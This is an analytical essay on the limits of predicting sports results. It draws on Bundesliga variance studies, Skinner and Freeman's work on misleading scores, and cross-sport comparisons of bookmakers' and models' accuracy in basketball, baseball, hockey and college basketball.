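S is a club's strength in goals per match, and V is the variance that luck contributes in one match. The measured variances fall on a straight line when plotted against 1/N. The line's slope is V, and its value at 1/N = 0 is Var(S), the variance that would remain after an infinitely long season.

For the seasons from 1987/88 to 2007/08, the line gave a strength variance of 0.215 and a chance variance of 3.03. Heuer and Rubner later repeated the analysis for 1995/96 to 2010/11 and found 0.21 and 2.95. The chance variance is close to the 2.85 goals scored per match, as it should be if goals arrive independently.

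With these values, luck accounts for 45 percent of the differences between clubs' average goal differences after 17 matches, and 29 percent after all 34. Points are an even noisier measure. If two clubs finish ten points apart, Heuer and Rubner estimate a 24 percent chance that the lower one is the stronger team.

In a single match, the strengths of both teams matter, so the variance due to strength is 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42. The share of the variance in goal difference that comes from strength is

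0.42 / (0.42 + 2.95) = 12.5 percent

or one eighth, before allowing for home advantage. Even someone who knew every club's strength exactly could not foresee the other seven eighths.

This fraction varies with the period. *From identification of random contributions to determination of the optimum forecast* (Heuer, 2020) found a strength variance of 0.34 and a chance variance of 2.71 for the seasons from 2005/06 to 2016/17. That puts the share due to strength at 20 percent, higher than the earlier one eighth mainly because the clubs differed more in strength. Heuer also refined the equation to account for the varying strength of opponents, which contributes to the slope V. This lowers the earlier 2.95 to about 2.74 for a single match and raises the one eighth only slightly, to 13 percent.

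### How close forecasts of half a season come

Heuer and Rubner tested how well the first 17 matches of a season predict each club's goal difference in the last 17. The correlation was 0.56 when they used goals and 0.65 when they used scoring chances. A forecaster who knew every club's strength exactly would reach only 0.73. Squaring 0.73 gives 0.53, so strength explains just over half of the variance in clubs' goal differences, even over 17 matches.

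The typical errors, in goals per club over the half-season, were as follows:

| What the forecaster knows | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the clubs | 10.5 goals |
| Scoring chances from this season's first half and last season | 7.8 goals |
| Every club's exact strength | 7.1 goals |

No forecast made at the halfway point can have an average error below 7.1 goals, because luck in the remaining matches alone produces an error of that size (√(17 × 2.95) ≈ 7.1). The best method had already closed about four fifths of the gap between a forecast made with no information and this limit.

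In *Optimizing the Prediction Process*, Heuer and Rubner (2014) predicted clubs' goal differences for the second half of the 2007/08 season. They predicted +21 for Bayern Munich, and the result was +24. For Wolfsburg they predicted −5, and the result was +12. An error of 17 goals is large, but one miss of about that size is not surprising among eighteen clubs when the typical error is near 8.

They also forecast single matches over five seasons, and each new source of information helped less than the one before. A forecast based only on home advantage had a log loss of 1.057 (lower is better). This fell to 1.013 when matches from the current season were added, to 1.004 with matches from the previous season, and to 1.000 with the clubs' market values. The final forecast was more accurate than that of the bookmaker Oddset, which had a log loss of 1.012. That is unusual for a statistical model,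 but the comparison covers only one bookmaker, and data from later seasons helped to set the model's weights.

### Why chances reveal strength better than goals

Scoring chances predict future goals better than past goals do, which seems odd if some clubs are much better at finishing. Bundesliga clubs converted from about 15 to 35 percent of their chances over a season. If those differences reflected skill, counting chances would miss an important part of a club's strength.

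Heuer and Rubner checked this by measuring how conversion rates varied over different numbers of matches, as they had for goal difference. After a full season, the variance between clubs was 0.0012, but only 0.0002 would remain in an endless season. The standard deviation of clubs' true conversion rates is therefore about 1.4 percentage points, around an average of 24 percent. Nearly all the rest of the variance is luck, which is plausible because a club has only about 190 chances a season, and with so few, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about three points.

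Because clubs convert chances at nearly the same rate, counting goals instead of chances mostly adds noise. Heuer and Rubner explain this with a coin-tossing contest in which tosses represent chances and heads represent goals. Suppose a team tosses a fair coin 20 times in each round, and a forecaster has to predict its number of heads in the next round. A forecaster who knows the number of tosses predicts 10, with an average squared error of 5. One who knows only the last round's number of heads predicts the same number again, and the average squared error is 10 because luck in both rounds contributes.

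Packing, a count of the opponents that a team's passes and dribbles get past, may measure a club's strength better than chances do. Heuer found that half-season statistics correlated with clubs' true strength at 0.82 for goals, 0.83 for passes, 0.90 for chances and 0.94 for packing, though the packing data covered only two seasons. He estimates that using packing would reduce the typical error over half a season to about 7.6 goals, from 8.1 with chances alone. A more informative statistic brings a forecaster closer to the maximum possible accuracy but does not change that maximum. It may also contain no information that the betting odds don't already reflect, as Pitcan found with shots on target.

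### From strengths to an accuracy

The same variances give an accuracy for single matches. The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. It assumes that the goal difference in a match follows a bell curve centred on

expected goal difference = 0.35 + home strength − away strength

where 0.35 goals is the home advantage. The curve's variance is 2.95, so its standard deviation is 1.72 goals. Since real goal differences are whole numbers, a value above 0.5 counts as a home win, a value below −0.5 as an away win and anything between as a draw. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x and m is the expected goal difference, then

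P(home win) = Φ((m − 0.5) / 1.72)

P(away win) = Φ((−m − 0.5) / 1.72)

and the rest is the chance of a draw. The gap in strength between two clubs also follows a bell curve, with a variance of 0.42. The table groups fixtures by that gap, to the nearest half goal, and puts all larger gaps in the end rows.

| Home strength minus away strength | Share of fixtures | Share if strength variance doubles | Home win | Draw | Away win |
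|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 2.7% | 8.6% | 16.8% | 18.4% | 64.7% |
| −1.0 | 9.7% | 12.0% | 25.2% | 21.4% | 53.5% |
| −0.5 | 22.6% | 18.6% | 35.3% | 22.8% | 41.9% |
| 0 | 30.0% | 21.5% | 46.5% | 22.5% | 31.0% |
| +0.5 | 22.6% | 18.6% | 58.1% | 20.3% | 21.6% |
| +1.0 | 9.7% | 12.0% | 69.0% | 17.0% | 14.1% |
| +1.5 | 2.7% | 8.6% | 78.4% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

The ceiling is the average of the largest probability in each row, weighted by that row's share of fixtures. This gives 52.3 percent, or 51.9 percent when averaged over every possible gap instead of seven. A forecaster who knew every club's strength exactly would be right in about 52 percent of matches. Three quarters of fixtures fall in the middle three rows, where the best pick is right between 42 and 58 percent of the time.

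Doubling the strength variance moves fixtures towards the outer rows and raises the ceiling to about 56 percent. Other changes have these effects:

| Change to the calculation | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Home advantage of 0.2 goals | 51% |
| Home advantage of 0.5 goals | 53.5% |
| Heuer's later variances (0.34 and 2.71) | 55% |
| Strength variance doubled | 56% |
| Matches four times as long | 68% |

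The values for home advantage cover a realistic range. Heuer and Rubner's figures imply about 0.5 goals for the seasons after 1995, and the recent goal ratio in Serie A implies about 0.2.

The data support several of the assumptions. Heuer and Rubner found no sign that some clubs gain more than others from playing at home, so using a single home advantage for all clubs is reasonable. Heuer, Müller and Rubner (2010), in *Soccer*, found no tendency for mismatches to end more or less lopsided than the difference in strength implies, which supports subtracting one strength from the other. A bell curve fits the clubs' strengths less exactly, because the Bundesliga usually has two or three exceptionally strong clubs.

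The weakest assumption is that goal differences follow a bell curve. This gives 21 percent draws, compared with 24.3 percent in the German matches cited at the start. Since a perfect forecaster in this calculation never picks a draw, underestimating draws makes the ceiling too high. Raising draws to 24.3 percent and reducing wins by favourites and outsiders proportionally would lower the ceiling from 52 to about 50 percent.

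Halfway through a season, Heuer and Rubner's best estimates of team strength had a typical error of 0.19 goals. By the same calculation, a forecaster using these estimates would average about 51 percent accuracy, only one percentage point below someone who knew the strengths exactly.

Pitcan's goal model was right in 53.4 percent of Serie A matches and the closing odds in 54.8 percent, both above the calculated ceiling of 52 percent. Both can exceed it because the calculation uses German data from earlier years, and the spread of team strengths differs between leagues. With Heuer's later variances, the ceiling almost equals the accuracy of the Serie A odds. The calculation fits Pitcan's view that accuracy is near a ceiling, but its uncertainty of several percentage points is too large to show how much further accuracy could improve.

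### How often the better team wins

In *Are soccer matches badly designed experiments?* (2009), the astronomer Gerald Skinner and the statistician Freeman treated a match as an experiment to find out which team is better, and calculated how often the score gives the wrong answer. They defined the better team as the one with the higher expected goals on the day.

They started with no opinion about either team, so that every pair of expected goals was equally likely, and used Bayes' theorem to update this after the final score. Their formula gives the following chances that the losing team was in fact the better one:

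| Final score | Chance that the loser was better |
|---|---|
| 1–0 | 25% |
| 2–1 | 31% |
| 2–0 | 12.5% |
| 3–1 | 19% |
| 3–0 | 6% |

Scientists often require at least 90 percent confidence in the result of an experiment, but most football scores don't show which team is better with that much confidence. Only 5 of the 64 matches at the 2006 World Cup did.

Across World Cup matches from 1938 to 2006, the average chance of a misleading result was 20 percent when one team won, and 27 percent when draws were included. If the best team in a World Cup reaches the last 16, it has to get through four knockout rounds. With a 73 percent chance of getting through each one, its chance of winning the tournament is 0.73⁴, or about 28 percent.

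Skinner and Freeman checked their figures by counting contradictory trios of results, in which team A beat team B, B beat C and C beat A. If each result had a 20 percent chance of favouring the worse team, about 16 percent of trios would be contradictory, compared with 25 percent if results were completely random. They found 17 contradictory trios among 147, or 12 percent. This suggests that results were slightly more reliable than the model implied, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

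The 20 percent does not mean that a forecaster could be right about 80 percent of matches that have a winner, because Skinner and Freeman's starting assumption allows for enormous differences between teams. They note that a more realistic assumption would make misleading scores more common. In the Bundesliga illustration, the favourite wins 52 percent of matches, draws 21 percent and loses 27 percent, so it loses about a third of the matches that have a winner.

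### Luck in the way goals are scored

Researchers can also study chance by looking at individual goals. For *The influence of randomness on goals in football decreases over time* (2021), Wunderlich, Seck and Memmert checked all 7,263 goals in the English Premier League from 2012/13 to 2018/19 for six signs of luck, including a deflected shot, a rebound, a long-range shot and unintended help from a defender.

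*Quantifying the role of chance in professional football*, from German Sport University Cologne, where Memmert works, reports that 46 percent of goals had at least one of these signs. They were more common in goals by weaker teams and in goals scored when the match was level. More than 60 percent of the matches studied ended in a draw or a one-goal win, so a single lucky goal could often have changed the result.

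The 46 percent does not measure how much of a match is unpredictable before kick-off. A strong team that shoots more often will also get more deflections and rebounds, so part of what counts as luck here is predictable from strength. A well-worked goal with no sign of luck can still be impossible to foresee. Heuer similarly points out that a player who controls the ball better scores more often on average, which makes the team stronger but does not remove the randomness around that average.

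The share of goals that showed some sign of luck fell from 50 to 44 percent over the seven seasons. The researchers suggest that better match preparation or better-trained players may explain the fall. This trend need not raise the accuracy ceiling, because as long as goals remain rare and arrive independently, the variance of the goal difference depends on how many goals are scored, whether or not luck played a part in them. The ceiling would rise only if the change also widened the gaps between teams.

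### Chance or missing information

The calculation counts everything except team strength and home advantage as chance, but some of that may be missing information. A team may be in unusually good form, or its coach may have found a tactic that suits this opponent, and someone who knew that could forecast better. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) makes the same argument about prediction in general. It distinguishes randomness that no model could capture from error due to a lack of knowledge, and argues that researchers often mistake the lack of knowledge for randomness. Error is irreducible only relative to the information available, and nobody can be sure that all the relevant information has been found.

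This is right in principle, but the variances show how much information would have to be missing. The total variance of the goal difference stays at 3.37, and anything the forecaster learns moves part of it from chance to signal:

| Ceiling | Variance the forecaster can foresee | Variance left to chance | Moved from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.42 | 2.95 | – |
| 60% | about 1.24 | about 2.13 | 28% |
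| 65% | about 1.82 | about 1.55 | 47% |

A forecaster would need to foresee more than a quarter of what now counts as chance to reach 60 percent accuracy, and nearly half to reach 65 percent. The news before each match would typically have to shift the expected goal difference by 0.9 goals for 60 percent accuracy and by 1.2 goals for 65 percent. The typical gap in strength between two Bundesliga clubs is only 0.65 goals, so form, injuries and tactics would have to matter more in an average match than which clubs are playing.

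Heuer and colleagues tested whether such large effects exist, without needing to know their causes. A team that is better than usual on a particular day should do better than expected in both halves of the match, whereas pure luck in the first half should not carry over to the second. Using twenty Bundesliga seasons, they measured how strongly the goal differences in the two halves were related and subtracted the part that team strength explains. For more precision, they also split matches in other ways, such as comparing the first and third quarters with the second and fourth.

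The remaining variance, which would be due to match-day effects, was estimated at −0.04, with a margin of error of 0.06. A true variance cannot be negative, but this estimate is consistent with zero. Even a variance of 0.08, two margins of error above the estimate, would be about a tenth of the 0.82 needed for 60 percent accuracy and would raise the ceiling by only about one percentage point.

The test covers injuries, tiredness, motivation and any other influence that lasts the whole match, whether or not anyone has measured it. It misses effects confined to part of a match, such as a plan to attack hard for the first twenty minutes. Teams also seem to settle for draws more often than independent scoring would produce, which could make the two halves look less alike and hide a small match-day effect.

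Heuer's later study used scoring chances, which are less noisy than goals, and found that a club's form does change, with its strength drifting by about 0.24 goals around its season average for roughly four matches at a time. For two teams, this adds 0.11 to the variance a forecaster could in principle predict. With the later Bundesliga figures, knowing both teams' current form exactly would raise the ceiling on accuracy from about 55 to 56 percent.

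Heuer then looked for effects that last only one match, such as those of a line-up or a tactical plan. With the effects of strength and form removed, the variance of the goal difference was 2.60. Random scoring alone should produce a variance of about 2.61 after accounting for the surplus of draws, which leaves almost nothing for one-match effects to explain. The two figures are uncertain enough that a small effect could still exist.

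Tactics change a great deal from match to match. In the passing data, the variance due to one-match changes was almost as large as the variance between clubs. A team might sit back and make few passes in one match, then dominate the ball in the next. But these changes had no detectable effect on goal difference, perhaps because coaches choose tactics that keep their team about as competitive as usual.

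Most of the remaining uncertainty is about events after kick-off. Fischer and Heuer mention red cards, injuries during play and refereeing decisions, and deflected shots are another example. Yan and Rahal's argument still applies to these, since no statistical test can prove that an event was unforeseeable. However, better knowledge of the teams would not be enough for a forecaster to reach 60 percent in an ordinary league. The forecaster would need new information to predict some of these events before the match began.

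## Why other sports are easier or harder to predict

Bookmakers' favourites win about three quarters of basketball games but only about three fifths of baseball games. Much of the difference between sports comes from how often teams score, how unequal the teams are, and whether a match can end in a draw. Few goals and frequent draws make football harder to predict, but the teams within its leagues are more unequal than those in some American leagues, which makes it easier.

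### More scores, fewer upsets

Suppose each score in a match goes to the better side with a probability of 55 percent, whatever happened before. With an odd number of scores, n, there can be no draw, and the better side wins if it gets more than half of them:

P(better side wins) = Σ C(n, k) · 0.55^k · 0.45^(n − k), for every k above n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways in which k of the n scores can go to the better side.

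| Scores in the match | Better side wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 11 | 63.3% |
| 51 | 76.4% |
| 101 | 84.4% |

The better side has the same edge in every row, but it wins more often in the lower rows because luck has more chances to even out. A typical football match is near the top of the table, and a basketball game, with dozens of baskets for each team, is near the bottom.

The number of times teams score matters here, not the number of points. An American football game that ends 27–20 has 47 points, but the teams may have scored only nine times. Bunker and Susnjak suggest that sports may be easier to predict when scores can be worth different numbers of points. The calculation suggests they are harder to predict, because a single lucky play affects the result more when it is worth seven points than when it is worth one.

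The number of scores does not fully explain how predictable a sport is. Baseball games average about nine runs, as many as there were scores in that American football game, yet baseball has far more upsets. Aoki and colleagues, whose work Bunker and Susnjak review, estimated how much skill and luck each contribute to results in four sports. Skill played the largest part in basketball, followed by volleyball, football and handball. Handball teams score many more goals than football teams, so something else must have made their results less predictable, most likely that the handball teams were more evenly matched.

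### Bookmakers' accuracy in five sports

Beal and colleagues give bookmakers' accuracies from a survey that three of them published in 2019:

| Sport | Bookmakers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Basketball | 74% |
| American football | 67% |
| Cricket | 64% |
| Baseball | 61% |
| Football | 54% |

These figures are dated and cover whole sports without separating leagues or formats. Format matters a great deal in cricket because five-day matches can be drawn, while one-day matches almost always have a winner.

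*Assessing win strength in MLB win prediction models* (Allen and Savala, 2025) tested six kinds of model on Major League Baseball (MLB) games from 2016 to 2019. The best model was right 62.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.0 percent for the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight and 53.1 percent for always picking the home team. A lead of six points over an established forecaster is suspiciously large. The inputs include team and pitcher statistics for the season in question, and if those are full-season totals, they contain information from after the games being predicted, a flaw known as leakage. The result is therefore weak evidence that baseball has become easier to forecast.

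Football's 54 percent measures accuracy across three outcomes (home win, draw or away win), so it should not be ranked with the other figures. Leaving out draws would raise it to about 73 percent, almost level with basketball, but would make football look too predictable, because nobody knows before kick-off which matches will be drawn.

A fairer method is to imagine that every drawn football match goes to a tie-break that either side is equally likely to win. A forecaster would then get half of the draws right. At Serie A's draw rate of 26.2 percent, this adds about 13 percentage points to football's accuracy, raising it from 54 to 67 percent, the same as in American football.

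The National Hockey League (NHL) settles games that are tied after normal time by overtime or a shootout. *How often does the best team win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) reports that about 25 percent of NHL games are settled this way, and describes these tie-breaks as roughly equivalent to coin flips. If a forecaster is right in 60 percent of NHL games, about 12.5 points of that come from guessing tie-breaks, which leaves 47.5 percent for a three-way forecast of the result after normal time. Football's figure for a three-way forecast is 54 percent, so by this measure it is easier to predict than top-level ice hockey, even though hockey's usual figure of 60 percent is higher.

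### How often the better team wins

League tables are a poor basis for comparing sports, because luck spreads teams' win percentages further apart in shorter seasons. *Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard deviation of win percentages as 0.21 in the National Football League (NFL), where teams played 16 games a season, and 0.084 in baseball, where they play about 162. If every game were a coin toss, luck alone would produce standard deviations of 0.125 and 0.039. Subtracting the variance due to luck leaves standard deviations of 0.17 for the NFL and 0.07 for baseball, so NFL teams are more unequal, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

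To avoid this problem, Ben-Naim and colleagues counted upsets, which they defined as wins by the team with the worse record. They put all the games of a league in date order and rebuilt the standings for each day. The baseball data covered about 163,000 games over a century. The method ignores home advantage and the margin of victory. It also treats the team with the better record as the stronger one, which is often wrong early in a season, so it probably overstates how often weaker teams win.

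Lopez and colleagues started from betting odds instead. They first checked that the probabilities implied by the odds matched the results of four American leagues between 2006 and 2016, and found no sign of bias. They then fitted this model to the odds:

log-odds of a home win = home strength − away strength + home advantage

Each team's strength could change from week to week and from season to season. They then drew 1,000 random pairs of teams from each league and calculated the stronger team's chance of winning at a neutral venue. The table gives their results for the four leagues, including the National Basketball Association (NBA). The last column gives the upset frequencies from Ben-Naim and colleagues. A "strong team" is one standard deviation above the league average.

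| League | Home team beats an equal | Strong team beats an average one | Better team wins, median | Team with worse record wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 62.0% | 65.9% | 67% | 37% |
| NFL | 58.9% | 63.6% | 64% | 37% |
| NHL | 55.5% | 56.1% | 57% | 41% |
| MLB | 54.0% | 54.5% | 56% | 44% |

Both methods show that basketball and American football have the fewest upsets and baseball the most. The averages do not show how much the sports differ in the number of one-sided games. The stronger team had more than a 75 percent chance of winning in about 27 percent of the simulated NBA games and 20 percent of the NFL games, but in almost none of the hockey or baseball games.

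These strengths combine the first two properties. A baseball team could be much more skilful than its opponents and still have a strength close to zero, because one game gives it few chances to turn skill into runs. The results therefore show how predictable the leagues are, but not how much of that predictability comes from the players and how much from the rules.

The odds also give a rough check on the bookmaker accuracies above. For a game with two outcomes, the Brier score of the home-win probability is 0.25 for a coin flip. If the odds are well calibrated, the favourite's accuracy can average at most

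0.5 + √(0.25 − Brier score)

The scores that Lopez and colleagues report give limits on prediction accuracy of about 59 percent for the NHL, 59.5 for baseball, 65.5 for the NFL and 74 for the NBA. The survey's figures for baseball and American football are slightly higher. Luck or a different choice of seasons could explain the difference, but the survey's figures are more likely to be too high than too low.

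Baseball teams rotate their starting pitchers, who vary in quality, so a team's strength changes from day to day. The ratings of Lopez and colleagues separated home wins from home defeats less well than the betting odds did, with an AUC of 0.573 against 0.605 (0.5 is guessing). In basketball, both had an AUC of 0.756. Knowing who will play therefore seems to improve forecasts more in baseball than it did in the football tests, where late news hardly changed them.

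### The "glass ceiling" in college basketball

Prediction accuracy also levels off in American college basketball, which has more than 300 teams with very unequal resources. In *Predicting NCAAB match outcomes using ML techniques*, Shi, Moorthy and Zimmermann (2013) found that machine learning only matched the simple formulas that analysts used, though they had expected it to do better.

They compared five learners: a decision tree, a rule learner, a neural network, naive Bayes and a random forest. Each trained on the seasons from 2008 onwards and forecast the following one, with about 5,400 test games a season. One set of inputs was the venue and each team's efficiency, meaning points scored and conceded per 100 possessions, adjusted for the quality of the opponents. The other replaced efficiency with four factors: shooting, turnovers, offensive rebounds and free throws. For the 2013 season,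 the accuracies of four of the learners were as follows:

| Learner | With efficiency | With the four factors |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 72.2% | 70.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Decision tree | 69.0% | 65.1% |
| Random forest | 68.8% | 68.9% |

The best published rating systems reached 74 to 75 percent accuracy, and the worst reached 62 to 64 percent, no better than always picking the home team. Training on more seasons did not produce better models. Shi and colleagues concluded that there seemed to be a "glass ceiling" at 74 to 75 percent, and that the choice of inputs mattered more than the choice of model.

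Their table only partly supports the second conclusion. Switching inputs changed the neural network's accuracy by 1.2 points, while switching from the neural network to the decision tree lowered accuracy by three to six points. The tree may have been poorly tuned, since the learners mostly ran with default settings. But the neural network and the far simpler naive Bayes were almost equally accurate. As in football, a bad choice of model lowers accuracy, but a more complicated model is not necessarily better.

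Shi and colleagues offer two explanations for the ceiling on accuracy. Forecasters may all use similar attributes that miss something important, such as experience or leadership, or a large share of games may be truly unpredictable. They propose testing the first idea with new attributes, and the second by checking whether the games that models get wrong have anything in common. Comparing the two halves of each game, as Heuer and colleagues did in football, would be a more direct test.

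Shi and colleagues also noticed that the best results in other sports were close to theirs. The similarity is probably a coincidence rather than a sign of a common limit of about 75 percent, because those results came from very small tests. The 76.9 percent for football is Huang and Chang's two-way figure, from only 52 matches. According to Bunker and Susnjak, the NBA figure of 74.3 percent comes from 30 games, and the NFL figure of 78.6 percent comes from a neural network that got 11 games out of 14 right. The standard errors are about 6, 8 and 11 percentage points, respectively.

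### Ice hockey and the 91.8 percent outlier

Bunker and Susnjak review three studies of the NHL, with accuracies of 59, 60.3 and 91.8 percent. Joshua Weissbock worked on the first two, so they are not independent. In the thesis *Forecasting Success in the National Hockey League* (2014), Weissbock reached 59.8 percent on 517 games and asked why the figure would not go higher.

Weissbock simulated an NHL season 10,000 times for each of several mixtures of skill and luck. The stronger team always won a skill game, and a coin toss decided a luck game. When skill decided 24 percent of games, the simulated win percentages varied as much as the real ones. A perfect forecaster would get all of the skill games and half of the luck games right, so the ceiling on accuracy was 24 + 76/2, or 62 percent.

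This is probably too high. In the simulation, the stronger team has the same 62 percent chance in every game, however small its advantage. In reality many games are between nearly equal teams. If strengths follow a bell curve, a more realistic estimate takes two steps:

true spread = √( observed spread² − 0.25 / games per team )

stronger team's average chance = 0.5 + 1.13 × true spread

The observed spread is the standard deviation of win percentages, and 0.25 divided by the number of games is the variance that luck adds. For the NHL, with a spread of 0.09 and 82 games, this gives an accuracy limit of 58 percent. Home advantage would raise it to about 59 percent, which matches the limit from the betting odds, so Weissbock's model may already have been as accurate as possible.

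Weissbock repeated the simulation for ten other hockey leagues and trained a simple model on each. The table adds the bell-curve estimate, without home advantage, for six of the eleven:

| League | Spread of win percentages | Simulated ceiling | Bell-curve estimate | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Hockey League | 0.086 | 60.5% | 57% | 52.6% |
| NHL | 0.090 | 62% | 58% | 59.8% |
| Swedish top division | 0.115 | 69% | 60.5% | 60.6% |
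| Kontinental Hockey League (Russia) | 0.137 | 70.5% | 63% | 61.0% |
| British Columbia juniors | 0.155 | 73% | 66% | 66.9% |
| Australian league | 0.191 | 76.5% | 68% | 64.8% |

Every row covers the same sport, but the simulated ceilings differ by 16 points and the bell-curve estimates by 11. The NHL and the Russian-based Kontinental Hockey League (KHL) were the two strongest leagues in the world, so quality of play does not explain the order. The NHL limited what each team could spend on salaries, while the KHL had a wide gap between rich and poor clubs.

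In 2019, Gu and colleagues obtained 91.8 percent accuracy in the NHL with ensembles, which combine many models. That result is very hard to reconcile with the figures above. Bunker and Susnjak credit the jump from 60 percent to more inputs, more games and better algorithms. But if anyone could predict NHL games that well in advance, betting on every pick would return a profit of roughly 80 percent of the stake. Tuning is unlikely to have uncovered an advantage that large in a market where the favourite wins less than 60 percent of the time.

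Leakage or the use of statistics from the games being predicted is a much more likely cause. According to the review, the researchers listed moving averages of team statistics as future work, which suggests that their inputs may not have been averages over earlier games. The review also says the data covered ten seasons, but it included only 1,230 games, exactly the number in one full NHL season. Neither detail proves what went wrong.

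Baseball has a similar outlier. Huang and Li reported 94.2 percent accuracy in 2021 using data from a single season, and Allen and Savala suspect that cross-validation inflated the figure. Cross-validation alone seems unlikely to explain the result, since another baseball study in their review also used it and reached only 58.9 percent. Huang and Li's inputs included hits, pitches thrown and innings pitched. If these were counts from the game being predicted, the model used information that was not available until after the game.

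### Is football becoming more predictable?

The maximum prediction accuracy for a league can also change over time. *Football is becoming boring* (Maimone and Yasseri, 2019) analysed 87,816 matches from the top divisions of eleven European countries between 1993–94 and 2018–19. It used the same simple model for every season to keep the comparison fair, because bookmakers' methods had improved over the period.

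They left out draws and built a network for each season, with an arrow from the loser of each match to the winner. A win raised a team's score more if the beaten team had a high score itself. They calculated the probability of a home win from the difference between the two teams' scores, based on the previous half-season of matches, and measured predictability by the AUC of these forecasts.

The AUC rose in seven leagues: England, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Portugal, Scotland and Spain. It stayed roughly level in Belgium and Italy, and fell in Greece and Turkey before recovering somewhat. All eleven leagues tended towards 0.75, about the same as the AUC for NBA odds, although the football figure excludes draws. Accuracy changed less than the title suggests. Under a bell-curve model, a rise in AUC from 0.70 to 0.75 adds about 3.5 points to two-way accuracy and less than 3 points to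 three-way accuracy.

Maimone and Yasseri also measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every team finishes with the same number of points and rises as points become more concentrated. Its correlation with predictability ranged from 0.41 in Belgium to 0.87 in Spain. They suggest a cycle in which winning teams earn more money, buy better players and then win more matches.

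The correlation fits the earlier finding that a wider spread of team strengths raises the ceiling. It is weaker evidence about money, which the study did not measure. The two quantities are also not independent, because both are calculated from results in the same season. Half a season in a league of twenty clubs has only about 140 matches after draws are excluded. Each season's AUC therefore has a standard error of about 0.04, so only the trend over many seasons is very informative.

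Other evidence supports a rise in predictability up to the late 2010s. Heuer's Bundesliga estimates show a wider spread of team strengths in the period ending in 2017 than in the one ending in 2011. The evidence since 2019 is thin and does not show a further rise. In Pitcan's Serie A data, the closing odds did slightly worse in 2025–26 than over the seven test seasons as a whole, but the difference is small enough to be luck. Home advantage, which Maimone and Yasseri found shrinking in all eleven leagues, has continued to fall in Serie A, which slightly lowers the ceiling on accuracy. It is therefore unclear whether the wider trend continued, but researchers could find out by running the same network model on the later seasons.

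American leagues have tried to prevent this kind of inequality with salary limits and drafts, in which the weakest teams get first choice of new players. Ben-Naim and colleagues found that upsets became more common over the decades in baseball and especially in the NFL, but saw no clear long-term trend in the NBA or NHL, which had adopted some of the same measures. Such rules may help keep a league balanced, but they don't guarantee it.

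The accuracy ceiling can therefore differ between competitions in the same sport and change over time. Rugby union is another example. Bunker and Susnjak report that the best of several models was right in about 93 percent of matches at the 2003 World Cup, while the best model for the 2015 tournament was right in 74 percent. The models differed and each tournament had only 48 matches, but the gap is 2.6 standard errors, and the weaker national teams had been catching up.
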